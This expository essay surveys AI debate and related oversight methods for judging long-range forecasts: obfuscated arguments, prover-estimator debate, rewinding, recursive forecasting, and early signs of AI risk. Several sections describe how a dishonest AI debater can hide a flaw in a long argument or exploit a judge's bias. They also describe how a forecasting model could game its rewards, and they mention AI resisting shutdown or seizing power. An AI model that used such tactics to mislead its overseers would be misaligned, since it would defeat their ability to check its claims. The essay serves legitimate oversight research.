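In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that each debater write out a full argument beforehand, so that the opponent could quote from it and point to any contradiction or unsupported statement. The reply was that this would work, and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only if the argument is short enough to write down. It would limit debate to the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who may also toss coins. MA is probably far smaller than PSPACE, the class in the original proposal.

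Another reader thought the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The researchers also saw this as the obvious next step, but they doubted that the honest debater could always defend the accusation. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but be unable to prove it to the judge.

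A more sceptical reader argued that most bad arguments do not hide a single faulty step. In this reader's view, people with different worldviews hold beliefs that support one another, so they will never agree on whether each step is valid. This seems true of some forecasts. If Bob debated somebody who thinks the past is no guide to fusion, they might disagree about nearly every base rate in the tree. Settling one leaf would not settle the dispute, so the judge would be no better off.

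Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021), was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice. He thought whatever methods make AI systems robust might also help here, but said he was very confused about how robustness and this problem were connected.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes the problem more precise by describing a worst case in which the first debater answers many sub-questions, exactly one answer is wrong, and neither side knows which. The opponent then has to check every step, so splitting the problem saves no work. One suggested remedy is to let the opponent set similar questions with secretly planted answers. If the first debater cannot answer those, the judge has reason to doubt that the debater could answer the original questions. This remedy works only for some kinds of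 problem.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show that the difficulty of finding a faulty sub-claim depends on how the sub-claims combine. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be wrong or irrelevant, so a few random checks will probably expose her. But if a claim needs all of its sub-claims to be true, one false sub-claim is enough to overturn it, and random checks will probably miss that sub-claim.

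Li and colleagues also prove that no debate rules can avoid this if the only way to learn the verdict on a leaf is to ask for it. Where every step must hold, the number of verdicts needed grows in proportion to the number of leaves. A debater who can locate the mistake another way could still do better, so the proof does not rule out a good debate about a long argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that also depend on the argument being stable.

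### An obfuscated forecast

Barnes and Christiano's recipe seems to apply to a chain of conditional steps, though they did not test forecasts. In the fusion forecast, for example, Alice again puts the construction step at 0.8. This time Bob has seen thousands of industrial schedules and is rightly confident that 0.8 is far too high. Alice claims that the company has already solved the engineering problems that usually delay a first plant, and that a first plant without those problems has an 80% chance of being ready by the end of 2037. She does not give Bob a list of power stations to check.

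Bob is sure these claims are not both true. The 80% must be too high if the engineering problems are solved, but it could be sound if they are not. He has no inside knowledge of the company's engineering, so he does not know which claim to attack.

Alice then defends the first claim by saying that suppliers have delivered working prototypes of every major part, and that a company with such prototypes has solved the usual problems. To defend the second, she says that unfinished engineering caused most past delays, and that everything else together adds only a 20% risk. All four statements sound reasonable. If she can keep this up for five or six levels, as in the logic example, Bob will think each leaf is 97% or 98% likely to be true but still be sure that the whole argument is wrong. The rule about conditional probabilities lets him state this belief accurately but gives him nothing to show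 the judge.

Bob's best answer may be a short argument, such as the base rate for first-of-a-kind power stations. A sensible judge might prefer that to an argument tree with dozens of leaves. But Alice can reply that fission plants are the wrong reference class, and she can make her argument for that as long as she likes.

A faulty step may be harder to catch in a forecast than in a physics puzzle, because it may be a probability that is only a little too high. A judge could examine that probability and see nothing wrong, whereas a judge who comes across a false statement about an iceberg has some chance of noticing the error.

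The fusion chain has only five steps, though, and Bob has time to question all of them. Some leaves are also quick to check. He could probably look up all 20 power stations in an afternoon, so Alice could not hide a false date among them for long. She could more easily hide an error in the steps that have no record to check, because the debaters can keep dividing those without reaching anything they can look up. The honest physics trees suggest how quickly an argument can grow. The tree for a puzzle about icebergs had more than 20 nodes and was nowhere near finished, and whether a new kind of power station will open on time is a much bigger question.

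### Knowledge with no short argument behind it

An honest forecaster may also know something without being able to argue for it. Barnes and Christiano hypothesize that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or a calculation. The other is to learn patterns from data and apply them to new cases. Debate is designed to check the first kind of knowledge. They think an expert can justifiably be 90% confident on many more questions than the expert could, in a reasonable time, support with a written argument that a layperson could check at every step.

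Barnes gave Filan the example of an AI system with a rule of thumb that worked well throughout its training. The system could defend the rule in a debate by stating how well it worked on each half of the training data. The opponent would challenge one half, and they would continue as with the primes. But neither debater would remember how the rule had performed on each example, because an efficient system discards that information once it has learned from it.

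No one seems to have measured how much forecasting skill is tacit. Some of it is clearly explicit, since anyone can follow a forecaster who counts past cases and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. The adjustments are harder to explain. When estimating the chance of another Korean war, a good forecaster may know from experience that the current state of relations should move the estimate by five percentage points rather than fifteen, but have no argument for five that a judge could check. AI systems that learn from thousands of resolved questions, like those that Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained, may depend even more on tacit skill, because the training rewards a good probability whether or not anybody can follow the reasoning.

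If so, debate could make forecasts worse. An honest debater might have to give up a well-founded forecast of 10% for a less accurate 20% that is easier to defend. Barnes suggested a reason for hope, since debate rewards systems for explaining themselves. People may forget how they reached a conclusion simply because they rarely need to remember, but systems trained through debate might learn to reason in ways they can explain to a judge.

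Forecasting has one advantage over Barnes's example because the outcomes of past questions are on public record. A judge could check how often a system's 10% forecasts came true without relying on the system's memory. But no AI system yet has a track record on questions twenty years ahead.

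## The case for trusting only arguments that survive small errors

An honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument may know roughly how likely each step is to be wrong, but not which step to attack. The usual rules make the debater choose a step, so that knowledge goes unused. A third position is that the debater should instead be able to say how likely each step is to be true, and that the judge should trust only arguments whose conclusions survive small errors in the steps.

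Code reviewers are often in Bob's position. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and most likely the programmer can't either. The reviewer can still refuse to approve the code until the programmer provides tests.

An earlier remedy was to make one debater write out the whole argument, much as a reader of Barnes and Christiano's post had suggested. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes this for tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. One debater writes down every step, the other looks for a mistake, and the judge rules on the disputed step. The honest debater then needs only a feasible amount of computation, even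 if the dishonest one has no limit, and the judge answers the same small number of questions however long the argument is. But writing everything out would be easy for the five steps of the fusion chain and much harder for the thousands of leaves that might lie beneath them.

### Probabilities instead of objections

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, does not need the whole argument in writing. Alice is the prover, who splits the claim and chooses which part to examine. Bob is the estimator, who only gives probabilities. A debate goes like this:

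1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability for "yes". Alice gets a small starting reward, which on average is proportional to the probability Bob gave her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. He can link them, for example by saying that exactly one is false.
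4. Bob's new probabilities imply a figure for the whole claim. If it differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. When the sub-claim is small enough, the judge decides whether it is true. Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict (1 or 0) and Bob's probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.

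Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the judge's verdict counts most. If the factor is 4 and Alice splits the claim only once, the starting reward is at most 1/16, the difference in step 4 has a weight of 1/4, and the difference in step 6 has a weight of 1.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 sub-claims that must all be true. One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the whole claim 0% and each sub-claim 99%, and adds that exactly one is false. Alice gets no starting reward, and she gains nothing in step 4 because Bob's new probabilities also imply 0% for the whole claim. If she then picks a sub-claim and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where it is true and loses 0.99 in the other case, for an average of zero. Saying 99% is too high also averages zero. Bob no longer has to find the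 mistake, and Alice earns nothing on average unless she knows more than he does about where it is.

That condition matters because if Alice knew of one sub-claim that was certainly true, she could pick it and be sure of gaining 0.01. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the debaters have to be similar systems and Bob has to know what Alice knows. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob has no defence against.

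If all 100 sub-claims are true but Bob lies by giving the same probabilities as before, Alice is certain to gain 0.01 from the judge's verdict. She would have earned 1/16, or about 0.06, if Bob had been honest. Because Bob gains by lying and Alice earns hardly more for a true argument than for an obfuscated one, the rules work only for some arguments.

### How to measure fragility

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how fragile an argument is with a number, ρ (the Greek letter rho). Let z* be the list of correct answers to the sub-claims, z a list that may contain errors, and M the rule that combines the answers into a conclusion. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever

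P(zᵢ ≠ zᵢ*) ≤ ε for every sub-claim i,

it follows that

P(M(z) ≠ M(z*)) ≤ ρε.

If each sub-claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, however the errors are linked. An argument with a lower ρ is more robust to small errors.

In the earlier example of a majority of published papers, suppose that 40 out of 60 support the claim. The conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the 40 are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, then on average 1% of them are wrong, so the chance that a quarter or more are wrong is at most 4%. That makes ρ = 4, the figure Li and colleagues give for any two-thirds majority, whether there are 60 papers or 6,000. In a debate with the stakes described above, Bob could deny the conclusion only by saying that at least a quarter of the 40 papers are wrong. At least one paper would then have a 75%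 chance or less of being right. Alice would pick it and gain at least 0.25, four times what Bob saved by lying at the start.

If only a narrow majority of papers supports the conclusion, say 50 out of 99, one error is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 50.

If a conclusion needs all q of its sub-claims to be true, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, qε (the union bound). The chance reaches that limit when no two errors occur together. For example, if one sub-claim is chosen at random to be false and the rest are true, each has a 1/q chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong. So ρ = q, which is also the value Li and colleagues give for this rule. A conjunction therefore gets more fragile with every sub-claim added.

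The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate defined stability incorrectly, which also undermined the main theorem. The old definition limited how far the probability of each sub-claim could shift given the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected definition limits the overall chance that each sub-claim is wrong, as above. The two definitions differ when errors occur together. Bob might say that there is a 4% chance that ten of the 40 supporting papers, chosen at random, are wrong, and that otherwise none are. Each paper then has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but once one is found to be wrong, the chance for the next is 23%, so the old definition did not count this as a small error. The debate tests only one sub-claim at a time, though, so it would penalize Bob only for an error of 1%. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, fixed it and joined the paper as authors.

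### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of times Alice splits a claim before the judge rules, and let the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her decomposition is ρ-stable, she can guarantee herself an average payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

however clever or dishonest Bob is. That is the half that makes debate useful. The other half makes it safe. Whatever Alice does, some strategy for Bob keeps her average payoff below

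a/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where a is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small margin. This holds even if her arguments are fragile or obfuscated. So an Alice who is right on 90% of questions earns at most nine-tenths of the guaranteed payoff, plus the margin, and could earn more by being right more often.

Bob's strategy takes more computation than Alice's. The proof gives him a probability for every combination of answers in a round, and q sub-claims have 2^q combinations. Five sub-claims have 32 and twenty have more than a million, so Alice has to use only a few at a time. The bound on Bob's computation also grows with 1/η², and the margin η has to be smaller than the guaranteed payoff to be useful. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by adjusting his probabilities until Alice can't tell them from the truth, which nobody could do without already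 having the true answers.

In Li and colleagues' version, Bob doesn't give probabilities. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and answers each one yes or no. Bob calculates ρ, and Alice loses immediately if it exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more to the conclusion. If Alice's claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim. Suppose she splits a claim into claims about 99 papers, and each of those into 99 more, always with a two-thirds majority. There are 9,801 leaves, but Bob has at least a 1 in 16 chance of ending on a false one, and he can repeat the debate until he does. He only needs to understand how the argument fits together. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only an average.

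Both versions treat a chain badly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that each halving of a long procedure gives a claim that two things are both true. They do not work out what Alice would earn this way, but it follows from their definition. A conjunction of two claims has ρ = 2, and a chain of n steps takes log₂ n halvings. The guaranteed payoff is therefore

1/2^(log₂ n + 1) = 1/(2n).

This is 1/16 for eight steps and 1/2,048 for 1,024 steps. Splitting the chain into all its steps at once would be worse, because then ρ = n and the guarantee is 1/n².

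A payoff that shrinks in proportion to the length of the chain is a weak result, because asking the judge about steps picked at random would find a single false step about once in n tries. If Bob's margin has to be smaller than 1/(2n), the bound on his work grows at least as fast as n², so he might as well read every step. This fits the result that no set of rules can do much better on a chain by asking only for verdicts.

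Denying a chain is far easier than defending one, because Alice only has to show that one step fails. If she can, errors about the other steps make no difference, and ρ is 1. But in a forecast, she usually doesn't know which step fails.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but she wrote in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that it should not change anyone's view much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had wanted rules to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and these rules reward neither. She noted that the 2025 definition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but Alice's reward for them may be too small to be useful in training.

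### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to play Alice and Bob. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on passages that were often several thousand words long. Alice defended one answer. At the leaves, larger commercial models replaced the judge, voting over several checks. They trained Bob in every iteration to lower his Brier score, but trained Alice only in every fifth so that Bob could keep up with her.

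Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and his Brier score was erratic. Alice's average reward stayed near or below zero, and she behaved much like the original model. In one transcript from a 3-billion-parameter model, her sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, while Bob answered close to 50% every time. An 8-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 iterations and did no better.

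Guan and Hou think the failures are structural rather than a matter of scale, though they do not regard them as a refutation of the theory. Their evidence that the failures are structural seems thin, because all three models were very small and the verdicts at the leaves were noisy. An Alice who cannot split a question sensibly does not meet the theorem's conditions, so the experiment could not show whether the incentives work when those conditions are met. It also used shallow trees and did not test obfuscated arguments. It does show that a guarantee about the best strategies helps little if training never finds them, and the tiny rewards for long chains would presumably make them even harder to find.

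### A forecast in yes-or-no claims

The theorem is about questions with a yes-or-no answer that Alice knows. "ARC will sell electricity before 2040" has a yes-or-no answer, but Alice cannot know it yet. The debaters would have to argue about the probability instead, for example whether it is above 20%. Some sub-claims would then suit the theorem well, such as "at least 8 of these 20 power stations opened within six years".

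"Investors are at least 70% likely to pay for the plant" is also a yes-or-no claim, but no record settles it. The theorem assumes that the judge's verdict on a leaf is correct. If the verdict is only an opinion, Alice learns to give answers that agree with it. One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always rated cheerful claims as probable. Irving replied that debate is a quick way to do an examination that would otherwise take enormous effort, and that a systematic bias can spoil the examination itself. A judge who is a little too optimistic about every new technology would have such a bias, and no rules for the debaters would entirely remove the problem.

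The choice of threshold also matters. With the invented figures for fusion, the forecast came to 21%. The claim that it is above 20% is fragile, because cutting the construction step from 0.40 to 0.35 lowers the forecast to 19.5%. The claim that it is below 50% is much sturdier, because even if construction were certain to finish on time, the forecast would rise only to 37%. To get past 50%, Alice would have to be badly wrong about several steps, or the chance that another company succeeds would have to be over 43% instead of 10%.

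Rules that reward only arguments that survive small errors will therefore give no useful answer to some questions where the honest debater is right. If the true chance is 21% and the only good argument for it is the five-step chain, an honest Alice who says "above 20%" cannot count on much reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this limitation, arguing that people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. The loss would be serious for a proof or a computer program, where one wrong step can ruin everything and careful people do get every step right, but it is smaller for long-range forecasts. Hardly anyone can tell whether a construction step deserves 0.40 or 0.35, so a judge loses very little by declining to choose between 19.5% and 21%.

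### Five lines of evidence instead of five steps

Alice can often avoid a chain by finding several separate reasons for the same conclusion. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that with a stable argument, someone who gives each sub-claim a 90% probability might give the conclusion 95%. They prove that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each basic judgment. The method goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts by taking a majority vote of the parts' outputs.

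Suppose Alice wants to show that the chance of fusion power on the grid before 2040 is below 50%. She might use

- the record of first-of-a-kind power stations,
- the record of fusion companies in keeping to their own schedules,
- the time earlier energy technologies took to get from a demonstration to a commercial plant,
- the views of engineers with no money in fusion, and
- the forecasts of people who have done well on similar questions.

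For each of these, she claims that it points to a figure below 50%, and the majority decides. If all five agree, three have to be wrong before the conclusion changes, so ρ is 5/3. The table compares this with a conclusion that needs all five claims to be true. The payoffs follow from the guarantee formula.

| Argument | ρ | Splits | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five claims that must all be true, split at once | 5 | 1 | 0.04 |
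| The same five claims, halved repeatedly | 2 | 3 | 0.06 |
| Five lines of evidence, all in agreement | 5/3 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Five lines of evidence, four in agreement | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Five lines of evidence, three in agreement | 3 | 1 | 0.11 |

The lines of evidence will probably agree about 50% and disagree about 20%, so this way of arguing gives only coarse forecasts. A debater can still learn something from the disagreement. Scientists who pool results from many studies drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes, and a judge could do the same with five lines of evidence in a few minutes.

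Barnes suggested that the honest side in the physics debates might have done better with arguments that survive small errors. But she and Irving agree that the argument also has to be short, and that Alice has to be able to answer every part of it. Barnes thinks it is easy to find things an AI system would know without having such an argument for them. Her example is a system that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation.

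The other difficulty is that the lines' errors may not be independent. If each of the five lines has a separate 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, shows that more evidence of the same sort would not help. With a correlation of only 0.01 between the errors, even ten billion pieces of evidence are worth no more than 100 independent ones. A judge who checks the pieces one at a time won't notice the correlation, because each piece is wrong no more often than expected.

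The post is about the 2025 version. The corrected definition allows for correlated errors, so a shared flaw does not break the guarantee about payoffs. But a shared flaw can still make most of the evidence wrong, and then the debaters follow the rules and reach a false conclusion. This could easily happen with fusion. The first three items on Alice's list all assume that the past is a guide to the future, which Mumgaard denies. If he is right, all three fail together, which is enough to overturn the majority. Bob should be able to point this out, but the judge would then have to answer the original hard question of whether fusion is different.

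### Doing without an honest opponent

All of these rules rely on an honest debater to catch a dishonest one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on this, and show that the judge can sometimes question a single AI system instead. This requires that the conclusion stay the same when a small share of the judgments behind it are wrong, so that a few spot checks are enough to expose a false conclusion. They suggest making judgments more reliable by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would correct a careless mistake about a leaf, but not an error everybody shared, such as too much optimism about investors.

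*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work this takes by relying on a developer's ability to save an AI system's state and return to it. The judge asks one question, restores the saved state and asks another. Much like the saved copies in cross-examination, the restored system has no record of the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit its first. In a test with handwritten digits, the checker typically needed only about 76 of the judgments used in the full procedure, which took a majority vote over as many as 67 million judgments by a six-pixel classifier like the one in the original debate experiment.

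The number of judgments to check is roughly 1/ε, where ε is the share that can be wrong without changing the conclusion. In a chain of n steps, one wrong answer can change the conclusion, so ε has to be below 1/n and the judge would need about n checks or more. Rewinding therefore doesn't reduce the number of checks on a chain. It also assumes that somebody has written out the full procedure beforehand, which people rarely do when they argue about the future. The judge could check all five of Alice's lines of evidence, but would still have to decide whether they are independent.

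## The case for checking against near-term events instead

The fourth position is that the judge should settle sub-claims by waiting for near-term events, and that AI systems should earn their rewards from those events instead of from winning arguments. A judge with five lines of evidence about fusion may still have to decide whether fusion is different from earlier technologies. More argument is unlikely to settle that, but events might. If SPARC produces net energy in 2028, Bob will have to give up any claim that it can't.

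### Forecasting the next forecast

Arun proposed recursive forecasting in April 2026 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It is meant for the model in the earlier thought experiment, called Requiem, which could forecast well at longer range but tries only when somebody will soon check the answer. In August 2032 its developers want to know who will win a presidential election on 7 November, so they spread the question over four dates:

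- On 7 August, Requiem predicts what it will say in September about its October forecast.
- On 7 September, it predicts its October forecast, and the developers reward the August answer according to how close the two answers are.
- On 7 October, it forecasts the election itself, and they reward the September answer in the same way.
- On 7 November, the result arrives, and they use it to reward the October forecast.

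Each reward comes within a month, the longest delay over which rewards influence Requiem's answers. Its incentive to answer honestly can be worked out backward from the election. In October, its best strategy is to give its actual estimate, because the election will soon test it. In September, its best strategy is to predict the October forecast. If the October polls seem equally likely to justify 70% or 40%, it should say 55%, which is also the probability it should give in September that the candidate will win. The same reasoning applies in August. Requiem might predict that it will make a mistake in October, but in October it can probably predict the same mistake and has an incentive to avoid it.

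Recursive forecasting closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning that uses later estimates to correct earlier ones. Its rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) the September one. The intermediate reward, r, is 0 and the discount for delay, γ, is 1, so the part in brackets is the September forecast minus the August one. The learning rate, α, sets how far each error moves the model. If Requiem's forecast was 60% in August and 55% in September, an α of 0.1 would move the August estimate to 59.5%.

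Temporal-difference learning, though, is meant to make a model better at estimating, while Arun mainly wants to give a capable model a reason to use the skill it already has. Arun hopes explaining the rewards to the model would help even before any training.

### How a bias grows from month to month

A chain of forecasts can also pass a bias back from one month to the next. Imagine a model that likes optimistic answers, so that it maximises its expected score plus a small bonus, b × p, where p is the probability it states. Let t be its target, which is the true chance in the last month and the next month's forecast before that. Under the Brier score, the model's best answer is

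p = t + b/2.

The last forecast is therefore too high by b/2. The one before it aims at this inflated figure and adds another b/2, and so on, so the bias grows by the same amount each month. Under the logarithmic score, the best answer is

p = t + b × p(1 − p).

While p is small, the amount added is roughly proportional to p, so the bias compounds. Arun describes the growth as linear under the Brier score and exponential under the logarithmic score. The table shows what happens if the true chance is 10% and the bonus under each rule is just large enough to raise the last forecast to 11%.

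| Months before the outcome | Forecast under the Brier score | Forecast under the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 12 | 22% | 28% |
| 24 | 34% | 58% |

A forecast made in December 2026 about the end of 2039 would need 156 monthly steps. With this bias, it would end up at or near 100% under both rules.

Errors grow like this when the model applies a bias at every step and predicts that its later forecasts will have the same bias. Many errors do not grow. If Requiem is bad at forecasting elections, that adds error once, in the October forecast, and the earlier forecasts inherit the error without enlarging it.

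Arun expects training to correct much of this, because a biased forecast misses its target every month. In the Brier example, forecasts would fall by an average of one point a month as the outcome approached, whereas sound forecasts should not drift predictably. If news typically moves a forecast by five points a month, developers would need about 100 monthly steps to clearly distinguish a one-point drift from chance. A model that answers thousands of questions could provide that many. But developers could collect them quickly only from questions that already exist in large numbers, and the bias on questions about 2040 may be different.

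### What the method needs

Someone has to score the last forecast against a trustworthy outcome. Otherwise Requiem could say 50% every month, predict its own answers perfectly and collect every reward. The outcome may also be hard to establish. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to judge, and warned that an agency's statistics may be reliable today but not when the forecast falls due. The fusion question is fairly safe, since a power station either sells electricity to the grid or doesn't.

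A model might also predict that someone will corrupt the measurement. Arun gives the example of asking which auditing technique will best expose misaligned AI systems. If developers can measure success only on systems they deliberately misaligned as a test, the model has an incentive to name the technique that will do well on that test, even if it would miss systems that became misaligned unintentionally. The method is weakest for questions such as whether AI systems will seize power, because the model may reason that those systems would then control its rewards. Developers could instead ask about warning signs that should appear well before any takeover.

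The forecast must also have little effect on the outcome. Arun describes AI companies that use a shared model to predict whether their rivals will keep to cautious schedules. The model predicts that most will speed up, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, which makes the forecast come true. A fusion forecast could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If investors trusted a published figure of 5%, they might refuse to fund ARC, and the finance step would fail.

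Finally, the model has to believe that its developers will do the scoring they promised. A promise to check next month is believable if they have kept such promises before. For a question about 2040, the first reward still comes next month, but it is a good guide to the truth only if later forecasters also expect honest scoring until 2040. A company would have to persuade its models that it or a successor will keep the system running for 13 years. Some models would also not respond to the rewards at all. If Requiem aimed to please its users rather than to score well, Arun's method would not help.

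### How much an early event could tell the judge

Recursive forecasting gives the judge a number but no way to examine the reasons for it. Near-term events can test those reasons separately. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes two hypothetical forecasters in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons in ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of building them. The other thinks those chances are 90% and 20%. Because the forecasts are identical, the final outcome cannot show which forecaster was better, but a judge could have compared them by watching from the start whether the regime survived.

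Some early events are more useful than others, and value of information measures the difference. Let U be the event in the forecast and C an earlier event that might be a crux. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use the formula

VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀).

Here p is the present probability of U, q is the probability of C, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities U will have if C happens and if it doesn't. H measures uncertainty in bits:

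H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

The uncertainty in a yes-or-no forecast, measured as entropy, is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The value of information of a near-term question C is the amount of this uncertainty that its answer would remove on average. This value is low for an event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen, and for a likely event that would barely change it.

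Suppose someone gives a disaster a 25% chance, and a crux has a 20% chance of happening. If the crux happens, the chance of disaster falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the chance rises to 29.7%. The present uncertainty is H(0.25) = 0.811 bits. Once the outcome of the crux is known, the uncertainty will be 0.335 bits with probability 0.2 or 0.878 bits with probability 0.8, for an average of 0.769. The value of information is the difference, about 0.042 bits, or 5% of the original uncertainty. The probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which used them to show what a fairly good crux looks like.

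SPARC is a less informative test. On the invented figures for fusion, the forecast is 21%. It rises to 24% if SPARC produces net energy by the end of 2029 and drops to 10% if it doesn't. Because success already seems likely, learning the result would remove only 0.015 bits of uncertainty on average, or 2% of the total. Learning whether builders finish ARC by the end of 2037 would remove 0.175 bits on average, or 24%, because the forecast would move to either 64% or 10%. However, a judge would have to wait eleven years for that result.

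In many forecasts, a judge would probably learn more from an event just before the outcome, when few steps remain, than from one soon after the forecast, when nearly everything still has to happen. There are exceptions, such as an early experiment that could rule out a technology altogether, but such events are useful mainly when people disagree about how they will turn out.

### Looking for early signs of AI risk

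In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the early events that would be most informative about a distant question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that might come before an outcome, showing the outcome's probability along each branch. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability substantially. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.

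The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions with precise conditions for a "yes". Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each of a shortlist of 13. They estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. They later rated more questions, including popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The table gives the highest ratings and, in the last row, the best question from the two sites.

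| Question | Deadline | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, at a cost of over $5 million | 2050 | 1.59% |
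| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |
| "Superalignment" succeeds | 2030 | 0.28% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. The popular questions are a weak comparison, because users of those sites choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected these as early signs of extinction. The interview questions still left nearly all the uncertainty in place. The best one is whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050, and if that happens, few people will need a forecasting study to know that AI is dangerous.

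The ratings also come from very few people. McCaslin and colleagues report that every question had at least one respondent who thought it was uninformative or nearly so, and that one person's strong opinion raised the score of the question about people losing access to money and voting. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI rated random subsets of the shortlist, so only four to six of them saw each question. They gave their second-highest rating for 2030 to a question the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of an earlier ranking. If informed people can't agree on which events matter, an AI debater can easily choose events that favor its side.

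People may even disagree about whether an event should raise or lower the forecast. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that experts thought a warning shot in which AI systems take rights away from many people would more than double the risk of extinction. Such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only a handful of experts had rated the question, and that a similar group in another of its studies had said warning shots involving many deaths or great damage would lower the risk. Unless Alice and Bob had written down their interpretations beforehand, each could claim that such an event supported their view.

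### Eight weeks of trying to agree

That other study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 22 people in April and May 2023 and published the results in March 2024. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The other eleven were experts who thought it a serious danger. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

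At the start, the median sceptic gave a catastrophe a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of even this small change came from the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's case well.

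The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an evaluation group then called ARC Evals, would find by 2030 that AI systems could operate autonomously, including resisting attempts to shut them down. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between the median pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The institute concluded that most of the disagreement about 2100 did not come from different expectations about 2030, at least on the indicators it examined.

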